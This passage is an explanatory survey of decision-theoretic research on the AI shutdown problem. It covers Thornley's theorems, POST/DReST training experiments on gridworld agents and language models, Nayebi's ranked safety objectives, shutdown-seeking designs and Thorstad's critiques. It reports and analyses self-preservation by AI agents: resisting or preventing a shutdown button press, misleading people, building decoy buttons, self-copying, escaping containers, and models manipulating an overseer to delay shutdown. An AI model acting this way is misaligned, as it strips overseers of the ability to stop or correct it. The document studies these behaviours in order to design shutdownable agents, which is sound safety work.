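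2. Carrying on after Prevent differs from carrying on after Leave only in what the agent tried to do, and the same is true of shutting down. The two indifference conditions mean that the agent doesn't mind this difference, so only the odds matter.
3. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a 90% chance of carrying on to a 50% or 10% chance.
4. Transitivity lets Thornley combine these comparisons, and Option Set Independence ensures that they still hold when all three actions are available. The agent prefers Prevent to both alternatives and so chooses it.

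By the same argument, an agent that prefers shutting down will try to cause the button to be pressed. Goldstein and Robinson propose building such agents, but Thornley defines the problem so that causing a press is a failure.

Since an agent loses nothing by trying, one that very slightly prefers carrying on chooses Prevent as reliably as one that strongly prefers it. If the agent has no preference either way, the theorem doesn't predict what it will do. Better Chances then implies that it has no preference between the three actions, so it might choose any of them, including Prevent.

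### The second theorem: useful agents usually have such preferences

The first theorem would not apply to an agent that never had a preference about its shutdown. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents can rarely lack such preferences. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness (the axiom that rules out preferential gaps). If an agent meets these conditions and has no preference between X and Y, then improving either one makes the agent prefer it to the other, and worsening either one makes the agent prefer the other.

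In the proof, Completeness means that any lack of preference is indifference, and Transitivity means that improving either of two equally good options breaks the tie.

Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts for people. To be useful, it should usually prefer finding more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. Suppose it can find between 0 and 5 facts in a short trajectory, which ends in an early shutdown, or between 0 and 5 in a long one. This makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, because the agent values each long one differently. At most 6 pairs can therefore be ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

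Ties make up a smaller share of the possible pairs as the agent draws finer distinctions. If it can find anywhere from 0 to 100 facts, at most 101 of the 10,201 pairs are ties, or about 1%.

For example, suppose the agent is indifferent between shutting down early with two facts and carrying on to find four. It then prefers carrying on to find five to shutting down with two, which gives it a reason to prevent the button being pressed. It also prefers shutting down with two to carrying on and finding only three, which gives it a reason to get the button pressed. Designers could make such cases rarer by making the agent less discriminating, but then it would often not care whether it found more facts or fewer.

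The theorem counts pairs of trajectories, and a real agent might never face most of them. Thornley says only that his result "suggests" that useful agents will often interfere. How often they interfere would depend on which situations they face, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged the argument on this point.

### The third theorem: patient agents pay to interfere

An agent might leave the button alone because interfering with it normally takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goal. Thornley's third theorem suggests that designers can't rely on this if the agent is patient, meaning willing to accept less now for more later.

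Here he assumes that a number, called a utility, measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. A trajectory can then be written as a list. For example, (6, 2, shutdown) means that the agent gets 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, and shuts down at the third. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, plus two further conditions:

- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that have the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown.
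- Patience: there are cases in which the agent gives up some utility early to gain more later, and in which it turns down extra utility early because this would cost it too much later.

Suppose an agent would rather have (7, 16) than (10, 10), and would rather have (10, 10) than (13, 4). It gives up 3 points now to gain 6 later, and turns down 3 extra points now that would cost it 6 later. Thornley compares (10, 10) with a trajectory in which people press the button after the first step:

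| How the agent ranks the two | What follows by Transitivity | What the agent is willing to do |
|---|---|---|
| It prefers (10, 10) to (10, shutdown) | It prefers (7, 16) to (10, shutdown) | Give up 3 points now and avoid the shutdown |
| It prefers (10, shutdown) to (10, 10) | It prefers (10, shutdown) to (13, 4) | Give up 3 points now and get the shutdown |
| It is indifferent | Both of the above | Either, depending on what is on offer |

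Completeness rules out the remaining possibility, a preferential gap between the two. Whatever the agent's preference about the shutdown, there is some case in which it accepts less now to control whether the button is pressed later. A more patient agent accepts a larger loss. If it would give up 5 points now, rather than only 3, to gain the same 6 points later, it also prefers (5, 16) to (10, shutdown) in the first case.

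In Thornley's example, any reasonably useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it doesn't mind whether it shuts down at once or after one further step in which it finds nothing, it also prefers finding the 101 facts to finding 50 at the first step and then shutting down. It would therefore use the resources that could have found 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

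The theorem describes which trajectories an agent prefers, but doesn't prove that the agent could trade resources for control of its button. Thornley infers that an agent would spend resources this way from its willingness to accept a lower score.

### How much would it pay?

We can see the effect of patience more directly in an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose it expects to earn 1 unit of utility at each of ten later steps, but there is a 50% chance that people will shut it down before the first of these steps. It can remove this risk by giving up some utility now. Its discount factor is the number by which it multiplies a unit's value for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.5, a unit is worth 0.5 one step later, 0.25 two steps later, and so on.

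The most the agent will pay is half the discounted value of the ten units, since it has a 50% chance of losing them:

| Discount factor | Value of the ten units now | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 7.62 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |

The calculation is the same as for the robot that disables its switch whenever doing so means giving up less than pV, except that V now depends on the agent's patience. If interfering with the button means giving up 1 unit of value, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 leaves it alone and an agent with a factor of 0.95 interferes. The difference grows with the length of the job. With a thousand steps left, the impatient agent would still give up only 0.5 units to keep working, while the patient one would give up as much as 9.5.

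Thornley thinks that training impatient agents is promising, for instance by giving them less reward for facts they find later. But impatience also makes an agent less useful. Suppose spending 1 unit now would produce 3 units five steps later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per step values the return at 2.3 and makes the investment, while an agent with a factor of 0.5 values it at 0.09 and doesn't. An agent with no patience at all would pursue only what it could get at the next step, and Thornley expects that it would look to us as though it were "flailing wildly".

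Designers who choose an intermediate level of patience have to make sure that interfering always costs more than the agent would pay.

### Could training make an agent dislike interfering?

The first theorem assumes that the agent isn't averse to trying to influence its button. Thornley sees training it to be averse as a natural solution to try, but doubts that this can provide real assurance.

Suppose engineers train the agent in a setting where it can block a person's access to the button, and give it less reward when it does, until it always lets the person through. It may have learned to dislike all interference with the button, or only blocking people's way. If it learned only the second, it could still mislead people, build a decoy button, get other agents to block the real one, or make copies of itself that don't respond to it. The engineers could train against each of these too, but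 they wouldn't know whether the agent had learned the general rule or just a longer list of things to avoid. Thornley thinks a list is a real possibility because "button manipulation" is a complicated concept with no simple formula.

The dislike might also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. The third theorem makes both worries worse, since a patient agent may be willing to make sacrifices to find a new method or overcome its dislike.

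Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for similar reasons, but Thornley's conclusion is more limited. He argues that nobody currently understands AI systems well enough to check whether such training has worked, so it can be at most part of a solution, but he doesn't claim that it must fail. Better methods for examining what a system has learned would weaken his objection.

### The 2015 and 2024 versions compared

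Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 theorems, which are about agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's first theorem needs neither Completeness nor Continuity, and Better Chances is only a small part of what the Independence axiom requires.

Giving up expected utility theory isn't enough by itself to make an agent safe to switch off. For example, a cautious agent might give extra weight to bad outcomes by squaring the probability of the good one, so that it treats a 90% chance of finishing its task as 81%, a 50% chance as 25%, and a 10% chance as 1%. If finishing is worth 10 and shutting down 0, it values Prevent at 8.1, Leave at 2.5 and Cause at 0.1. This agent doesn't maximise expected utility, but it still chooses Prevent.

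Soares and colleagues showed that certain agents have an incentive to manipulate the button, and Thornley's first theorem gives conditions under which an agent reliably acts on that incentive. His other two theorems describe trade-offs. As an agent becomes more discriminating and more patient, it becomes more useful but harder to shut down safely.

When Soares and colleagues proved that a formula failed, they could try another formula. Thornley's theorems give researchers a list of conditions to check, because people can be sure an agent will leave its button alone only if it breaks at least one of them. If designers are only 60% confident that their agent breaks at least one condition, they can't be more than 60% confident that it will never try to manipulate the button. Breaking a condition isn't enough, though, since an agent with circular preferences about ice cream breaks Transitivity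 but could still prevent a press.

The narrower statement of the problem also leaves out parts of corrigibility, such as repairing broken safety measures, accepting modification, and passing corrigibility on to successors. An agent could notice the wire to its button corroding, leave it unrepaired, and still meet Thornley's three conditions, because failing to repair a button is not the same as trying to prevent a press. It could also build machinery with no off switch because that was cheaper. It would break the second condition only if it did so to avoid its own shutdown.

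Thornley limited his theorems to the button. He still thought it mattered that agents maintain the button, create subagents that people can shut down, and avoid managing the news, but he left these tasks to training. In the summary of his contest entry that AI Alignment Awards published, he claimed that engineers could train agents of his design to do all three. The narrower problem was easier to state and prove things about, but a solution to it would solve less of the problem that Soares and colleagues had posed.

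### Which condition should an agent break?

For each condition, Thornley asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to break it, and whether breaking it would help people to shut the agent down. His assessments are brief:

| Condition | Theorems that use it | Prospects for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All three | Shows some promise, but the known designs have other faults |
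| Transitivity | All three | Perhaps possible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Completeness | Second and third | A subject for further work |
| Backward Induction | First | The agent couldn't think even one step ahead |
| Better Chances | First | The agent couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Perhaps possible, but hard to see how it would help |
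| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | Part of a solution at most |
| Patience | Third | Makes the agent easier to stop but less useful |

The entry for Option Set Independence refers to Armstrong's indifference method, in which an agent's reward for shutting down always equals the value of the best work it could do instead. If that work is worth 9, the agent is indifferent between doing it and shutting down. If a job worth 13 becomes available, the reward for shutting down rises to 13, and the agent now prefers shutting down to doing the job worth 9. The third option has changed its preference between the first two. Thornley classes the 2015 agents as breaking this condition, which explains why his theorems don't apply to them. These agents still build arms to press their own buttons and neglect their successors.

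He found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes. In his contest entry he had called completeness the most promising condition, and when the paper appeared he was already working on agents that violate it.

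## Which rules of rational choice have researchers proposed to drop?

Researchers have gone furthest in dropping completeness. Thornley worked out which preferential gaps an agent would need, and he and his colleagues have trained small agents and language models to have them. The trained systems' choices depend much less on how long they will keep running, but the systems also pass up gains they could have had by running longer. Other researchers rank obedience above the task, and a strict ranking gives up continuity. Still others keep the axioms and change the problem, either by letting the agent seek its own shutdown or by splitting the agent into two decision-makers.

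### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's second theorem showed that an agent with complete preferences can have only a few ties between shutting down early and carrying on. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference in any such comparison. He calls the condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. It has two parts:

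- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same length of time.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories in which it shuts down after different lengths of time.

The agent in the earlier example can find between 0 and 5 facts before an early or late shutdown. Under POST, it prefers more facts to fewer when comparing two short trajectories or two long ones, but it has no preference in any of the 36 comparisons between a short trajectory and a long one. If the long trajectory improves from four facts to five, the agent still has no preference between it and a short trajectory with two. Its lack of preference is therefore a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, and the theorems that assume completeness don't apply to it.

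"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A POST agent that knows exactly what each action leads to picks a length at random and then does the best it can within that length.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, answer the worry that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They reply that an agent in the wider world never knows exactly what will happen. It chooses between lotteries, most of which leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the safety of the design depends on how an agent with gaps in its preferences makes these choices.

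### From POST to neutrality

Thornley and colleagues want the agent to be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdowns. POST doesn't guarantee this by itself. They compare an agent that satisfies POST but isn't neutral to a person who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin, then pays to bias the coin. That person could have chosen the option directly for free. The researchers expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour from advanced agents.

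Their fuller argument adds three conditions:

- If the agent has no preference between two lotteries, it prefers not to pay to shift probability from one to the other.
- The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the options that remain.
- Resisting shutdown always has a cost. For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is better for the agent at some trajectory length and no worse at any.

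Thornley also proves that POST and some further conditions imply a more precise rule, which he calls Neutrality+. For each option, the agent adds up the utility it expects at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 4 if people press its button and 10 if they don't. It can lower the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, but the effort lowers its utility by 1 either way. The effort would reduce the sum from 14 to 12, so the agent doesn't make it.

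| | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if people press | 4 | 3 |
| Utility if nobody presses | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of a press | 50% | 10% |
| Expected utility | 7 | 8.4 |
| Sum that a neutral agent compares | 14 | 12 |

An expected-utility maximiser stops people from pressing the button, but a neutral agent doesn't interfere with it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares the neutral agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still work and make plans, but wouldn't use any resources to stay alive. The corrected agent of 2015 planned only for the case in which nobody presses the button, whereas the neutral agent also gives weight to the case in which somebody does.

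The argument depends on the condition that resisting always takes some effort. If preventing the press took none, both sums would be 14 and the agent might either resist or allow it. Resistance usually uses up time, energy or computing power, but some kinds might use so little that the agent doesn't register the loss. Thornley and colleagues call their argument plausible but "somewhat speculative", and propose testing whether language models obey conditions of this kind.

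### A reward for varying the length

An ordinary reward teaches an agent to choose whichever length pays more. To train for POST, Thornley and colleagues invented "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", or DReST. The agent repeats the same task many times in a series, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In a simple world where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin is

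λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. k is the number of available lengths, the current run is the i-th in the series, and a is the number of earlier runs of the same length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first ten runs. In the eleventh run, the formula multiplies the reward for another long run by 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and the reward for a short run by 0.9^−5, or about 1.69. The agent would do best to switch, but it can't tell that it has been choosing the long one every time. It has to use the same policy in every run, and the best such policy is to choose each length half the time.

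Dividing by m, the most the agent can collect in a run of a given length, lets short and long runs earn the same score before the discount. If the best coin in a short run is worth 2 and the best in a long run is worth 4, collecting either one earns a full score. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward over a series of two or more runs is equally likely to choose either length and collects as much as possible at each.

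### The gridworld experiments

Thornley and colleagues first tried this on a small grid. A run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a cell with a "shutdown-delay button", which adds four more. With the extra time the agent can reach a coin worth 3, and without it the best coin is worth 2. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs, and measured two quantities:

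- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.
- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a measure of randomness. With two lengths it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

These agents were lookup tables that learned a single grid. Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 they had never seen.

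| Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, single grid, ordinary reward | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 2024, single grid, DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2026, unseen grids, PPO with ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 2026, unseen grids, PPO with DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 2026, unseen grids, A2C with ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 2026, unseen grids, A2C with DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the agents with the ordinary reward on the unseen grids, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids. The DReST agents also learned to collect coins about as fast as the ordinary agents, although they had to repeat each grid 32 times.

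In a real task, designers may not know m, the best possible result at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained agents without dividing by m, in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. This standard is loose, because an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time still scores 0.5. The researchers think it is enough, because someone who tosses a biased coin still has no reason to give anything up to bias it further.

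### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the coin problem. The model reads that it can press a button for more time and that it can't reach the larger coin otherwise. On 1,000 new prompts, a model trained with an ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. A model trained with DReST did so 436 times, took the smaller coin without pressing the button the other 564 times, and never chose an option that wasted its time.

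Those prompts test POST, but the safety argument depends on neutrality between lotteries. In June 2026 the researchers published a new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that tests for this neutrality. They trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks where each option had a guaranteed result. They then tested the models on 500 choices like the one between leaving the button alone and preventing a press, in which influencing the shutdown raises the average score but lowers the score at every length.

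| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts on which this is the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models had seen no lotteries during DReST training, so this is some evidence that POST leads to neutrality. But the result is still far from neutrality itself, which requires that the agent never give up anything to influence its shutdown. A model that did so 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of doing it at least once in ten independent choices.

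The researchers also tested whether the models had learned neutrality or just a habit of leaving shutdown alone. Qwen tended to influence the shutdown when this improved its score at every length, and was close to indifferent when it didn't affect those scores. Llama stayed reluctant even when influencing the shutdown was better at every length. This mistake is on the safe side, but it suggests that Llama learned something cruder than neutrality. In an earlier test, the smaller Llama model could choose to delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

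### What a neutral agent gives up

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these agents lose a lot of reward by being neutral. He describes a grid with two coins, where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent can collect both coins in five steps but only one in two. An ordinary agent usually presses the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time, so it averages at most 1.5 coins instead of the 2 it could collect by always pressing.

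By the researchers' measure, both agents are perfectly useful, because each collects everything available in the time it has. Thorstad points out that the neutral agent's loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent an average of 50.5. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths loses at most half of what was available, on average.

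Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that either way they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Likewise, a neutral agent does its best for each possible length of its life and ignores its power to change that length. Thorstad thinks agents should often prefer longer runs, because they can use the time to do more good.

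Cullen and colleagues had acknowledged that the expected number of coins would match the everyday notion of usefulness better than their own measure does. But they wrote that an agent could do well on expected coins only by reliably choosing the longer run. That would be a preference about when it shuts down, and they think agents with such preferences are liable to resist shutdown. Thorstad reads them as compromising on the requirement that the agent pursue its goals competently.

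Thornley argues that agents satisfying Neutrality+ would also be useful in the everyday sense, since they don't choose at random in ordinary tasks and they make good use of whatever time they have. This answers part of the objection. But while a neutral agent that people leave running for a year will plan for the year, it won't use resources to get a second one, even if its users would like the extra work. People would have to extend the run themselves.

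How much an agent loses depends on how often it has to prolong its own operation to be useful, and nobody has measured this outside toy settings. The grids were an extreme case because pressing the button was the main way to get a better result. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and then count what they achieve in total. Thorstad also doubts that shutdown resistance is common or dangerous enough to justify such losses.

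### Ranking obedience above the task

The continuity axiom implies that no outcome matters infinitely more than another. An agent that puts obeying its shutdown instruction strictly before everything else violates this axiom. Let A be obeying and finishing a task, B obeying and achieving nothing, and C disobeying. The axiom requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B, but the agent ranks any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of C below B.

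Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a ranking of this kind in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which he presents as the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. His agent has five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
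5. Do the task.

He calls the ranking lexicographic, meaning that it works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. But he builds it by giving each objective a finite weight and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The first objective scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so an agent that doesn't wait loses 86 points. It could gain at most 44 points on truthfulness, 21 on side effects and 20 on the task, and nothing on the switch, because waiting already leaves the switch alone. The agent waits because those possible gains add up to only 85 points.

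If the task could instead be worth anything from −11 to 11, the possible gain would be 87 and the guarantee would fail. Nayebi's agent therefore still maximises a single sum and satisfies continuity. The button is safe only because the designers limited how much the task can matter and chose the weights to suit that limit.

This agent also waits in cases where the uncertain robot in the off-switch game wouldn't. In the file-deletion example, an assistant that always asked earned 1 point on average, while one that sometimes acted without asking earned 1.75. Nayebi's assistant always asks, but it can include a truthful message with its request. If it tells the person whether the code is legacy or modern, the person can run the code in just the two cases where it helps, and the average rises to 2.

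Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, which covers the requirement about successors. For these agents he proves a limit on the probability of a violation but does not rule violations out. The limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its objectives and how well it plans. In the single-step case he assumes that the learned objectives are close to the intended ones in every possible history. Carey's robot with the sign error does not meet that assumption, and engineers would have trouble checking whether a trained system does.

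He also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. An agent can wait for permission and still do harm if the person approves the wrong things. But he shows that his agent doesn't leave people worse off on average if they shut it down whenever they have reason to and shutting down is safe. If an attacker has altered an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility, although auditors can check it over a limited number of steps.

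### An infinite gap, and answers people can't compare

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue for making some values infinitely larger than others, which is what "non-Archimedean" means. In their version of the shutdown problem, a robot learns what a person wants, including whether they want it to shut down. They first assume that the value of the task and the value of the shutdown instruction are independent, so the robot adds them.

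This model fails in two ways. First, a robot that gets a fixed 5 points for shutting down may do so when nobody has asked it to. Designers can avoid this by making the value depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is good after "shut down" and bad after "carry on". Second, a robot that gets 5 points for obeying will still evade a shutdown instruction if finishing its task is worth 8. Raising the 5 to 20 only moves the problem to tasks worth more than 20. Benavoli and his co-authors therefore rank the instruction above the task, so that no number of points for the task can outweigh it. They suggest ranking a chatbot's system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, above users' requests in the same way.

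The requirement in their title holds within this model, but Thornley's neutral agent doesn't need to place an infinite value on obedience, because it doesn't add that value to the value of its task. Ranking obedience strictly above the task also creates a problem. Soares and colleagues worried in 2015 that an agent might use enormous resources checking that it could still shut down. Almost any action carries some tiny chance of interfering with an instruction, so an agent that cares infinitely more about obedience might never consider its task. Benavoli and his co-authors add that a robot would find the two levels of value hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

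Researchers have also proposed dropping completeness for the person's preferences instead of the robot's. AI companies train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who finds two answers incomparable has to pick one anyway, and may pick the other the next day. A robot that assumes the person's preferences are complete then takes them to be irrational, which weakens its reason to defer to them. If its model of the person allows for incomparable options, it can recognise that these choices aren't mistakes.

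### An agent that wants to stop, and an agent divided in two

Goldstein and Robinson drop the ban on seeking shutdown in their proposal for AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get such a system to do useful work by offering to shut it down in return. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and ordinary work a secondary one. The AI would sit inside a weak container with an off switch just outside it, and a much stronger container would surround both. Any dangerous ability should be enough to break the weak container. For instance, a single visit to a certain public website could trigger the shutdown, so an AI that gained free access to the web would use it to switch itself off. Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The AI might choose a destructive way of stopping, or launch other AIs first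 to make sure it stays off. Its owners might strengthen the inner container every time the AI escaped, until the safeguard was worthless, or come to depend on the AI before it found the way out. Thornley and colleagues add that the AI might misbehave on purpose to get people to press the button.

In a 2024 forum post, Wentworth and Lorell drop the assumption that the system has a single set of preferences. Their design has two subagents that must choose actions together. One pursues the ordinary goal and plans as though something outside the system had fixed the button as unpressed. The other wants a proper shutdown and plans as though the button had been fixed as pressed. Neither has a reason to influence the button, because each treats the button's position as settled. The second subagent should also help with the construction machines of 2015, since it would do very badly if nobody could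 stop them. But both subagents plan on assumptions that may be false, so the design could make the same bad bets as earlier indifferent agents. Its behaviour also depends on how the subagents settle their disagreements.

### What the proposals share

Each proposal tries to make the button safe without first giving the agent the right goal. A neutral agent may pursue a harmful goal while it runs, and Nayebi's safety objectives barely address whether the task is worth doing. Designers must instead get something simpler right, such as the agent's indifference to how long it runs, a set of weights, or the strength of a container. Thornley and his colleagues argue that length is a good choice because engineers can observe it directly and reward it accurately, and because neutrality is simple enough to carry over to new situations. They haven't yet tested neutrality against other conditions.

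Successors remain a weak point for most of these designs. In a discussion of the June results, one of the researchers conceded that POST doesn't guarantee anything about subagents, because an agent would create them if doing so helped at every length. The researcher expected exact copies to be neutral too, and thought that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide subagents from people. Nayebi's proof covers successors, but only inside his model.

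Cullen and colleagues name three proposals that researchers have tested experimentally: safe interruptibility, Hudson's corrigibility transformation, and POST. Researchers have tested safe interruptibility in gridworlds. Hudson tried the transformation on language models by describing the new goal in a prompt, while Cullen and colleagues changed the models through training. Cullen and colleagues' language models had at most 8 billion parameters and chose from short lists of written options. They next plan to try DReST on models that use computers, browse the web and work in a command line.

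## Does the decision-theory version describe the AI systems that exist now?

The theory describes current systems only in part. Some keep working after someone tells them to stop, as it predicts for an agent that cares about its task. But adding one sentence to the instructions can reduce how often this happens from almost always to almost never, and some agents interfere with a shutdown even when they have no task to protect. It is also disputed whether the theorems apply to an agent that people have asked to stop.

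### What a request changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad asks whether existing arguments support the claim that a misbehaving AI system may be difficult to switch off. People who fear an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, make this claim in reply to the common objection that we can always switch such a system off. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from this.

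He therefore narrows Thornley's definition to cases where the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe. In those cases, the agent has to accept shutdown and not try to prevent a request for it. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent that encourages its own shutdown before a disaster is helping people.

Thornley's first theorem implies that an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent a button press. Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog generally prefers eating something disgusting on a walk to leaving it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so and does.

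A request to stop could change an agent's choice in two ways. The first is by changing its beliefs, since the people asking may have seen a danger that it missed. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10, shutting down 0 and a disaster −1,000. An agent that puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% values carrying on at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. If the request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and it prefers to shut down. Thorstad credits this reasoning to the work behind the off-switch game.

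The other way concerns the options the agent is choosing between. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tried to influence its button. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would mind having done so after they asked it to stop. Such an agent doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley's side has two good answers. First, the belief argument works only if the request raises the agent's estimated probability of disaster enough. If that estimate rises to just 0.5%, carrying on is still worth 4.95, and the theorem applies again. Second, the button is meant for agents with the wrong goals, and such an agent may draw the wrong conclusion from a request, as Carey's robot with the sign error did.

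The other answer is that an agent that would obey a request may still prefer that nobody makes one, and it can act on that preference before anyone does, just as a dog that always obeys still has a reason to eat out of earshot. Thorstad's conditions forbid this, but a request can't change the beliefs of an agent that has made sure not to receive it. An agent that broadly respects people's wishes would also avoid such evasion, but that requires more than obedience.

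Thorstad replies that his opponents need a further premise, that advanced agents will be badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it. He thinks this is much stronger than Thornley's claim that agents won't always do what we want. He says his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but "he will not eat me". This is a fair point against anyone who treats the theorems as proof of coming catastrophe. It matters less for Thornley's engineering question, because an agent that ignores a stop request while deleting the wrong files is a problem even if nobody dies.

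### Would most goals favour staying on?

Omohundro and Bostrom's older argument is that an agent would resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Staying on may serve one goal and harm another, so whether the agent would resist depends on its goals and how it weighs them. Catastrophes would also defeat many goals, such as running a successful hotel, which requires guests.

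Gallow questioned the argument even for agents whose basic desires are picked at random. He found that such agents are biased towards keeping their present desires and towards choices that leave them more choices later. But he found no bias towards survival, and concluded that we "should not give better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival. Some random desires, for example, might be satisfied just as well without the agent.

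Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers that the argument doesn't need random desires, because stopping early makes any goal that takes time harder to achieve. Clark concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it can't predict what an agent will do. Developers also don't choose goals at random. They train agents to finish long tasks, which favours Clark's side, but also to follow instructions, which favours Thorstad's.

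Clark also challenges the hope that a well-meaning agent would leave its overseers alone. An agent that aims at human welfare has a reason not to kill people, but it may still benefit from weakening their power to overrule it, which need not hurt anyone. Even if this does hurt the overseers, they may be too few to change the agent's decision. Suppose 1,000 people can stop an agent that serves 8 billion, and bringing them under its control would destroy all their welfare. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the loss is one eight-millionth of the total, so the agent gains if working without interruption improves its results by more than that.

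This argument assumes that the agent adds up welfare across people, treats its goal as settled, and sees no value in correction. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to protect them, and that reason doesn't weaken as the population grows. Clark also notes that the argument doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, like those Thornley proposes.

### What training leaves open

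In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that training itself makes shutdown avoidance likely. In their model, training determines how an agent behaves in the states it has visited, but leaves open how much reward it attaches to states it has never seen. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training.

Suppose a trained agent reaches a new place where it can either shut down or enter one of nine rooms and stay there for good. The model treats being off as another state with its own reward. If we randomly assign ten different rewards to these ten states, the off state gets the highest reward in one case out of ten. In the other nine, a patient agent stays on because it can collect the best room's reward indefinitely.

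The proof starts with any reward function that makes the agent shut down, and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms. The new function fits the training equally well, but a patient agent that has learned the new function won't shut down. Each additional room provides another such function, so adding rooms can make the share of functions that lead to shutdown as small as one likes.

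Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Most people have never come across an unattended albino snake, but they know not to steal one, and they don't become more likely to steal it when someone points out that they could also use it to scare children. Modern AI systems similarly apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in some situations may well honour them in others.

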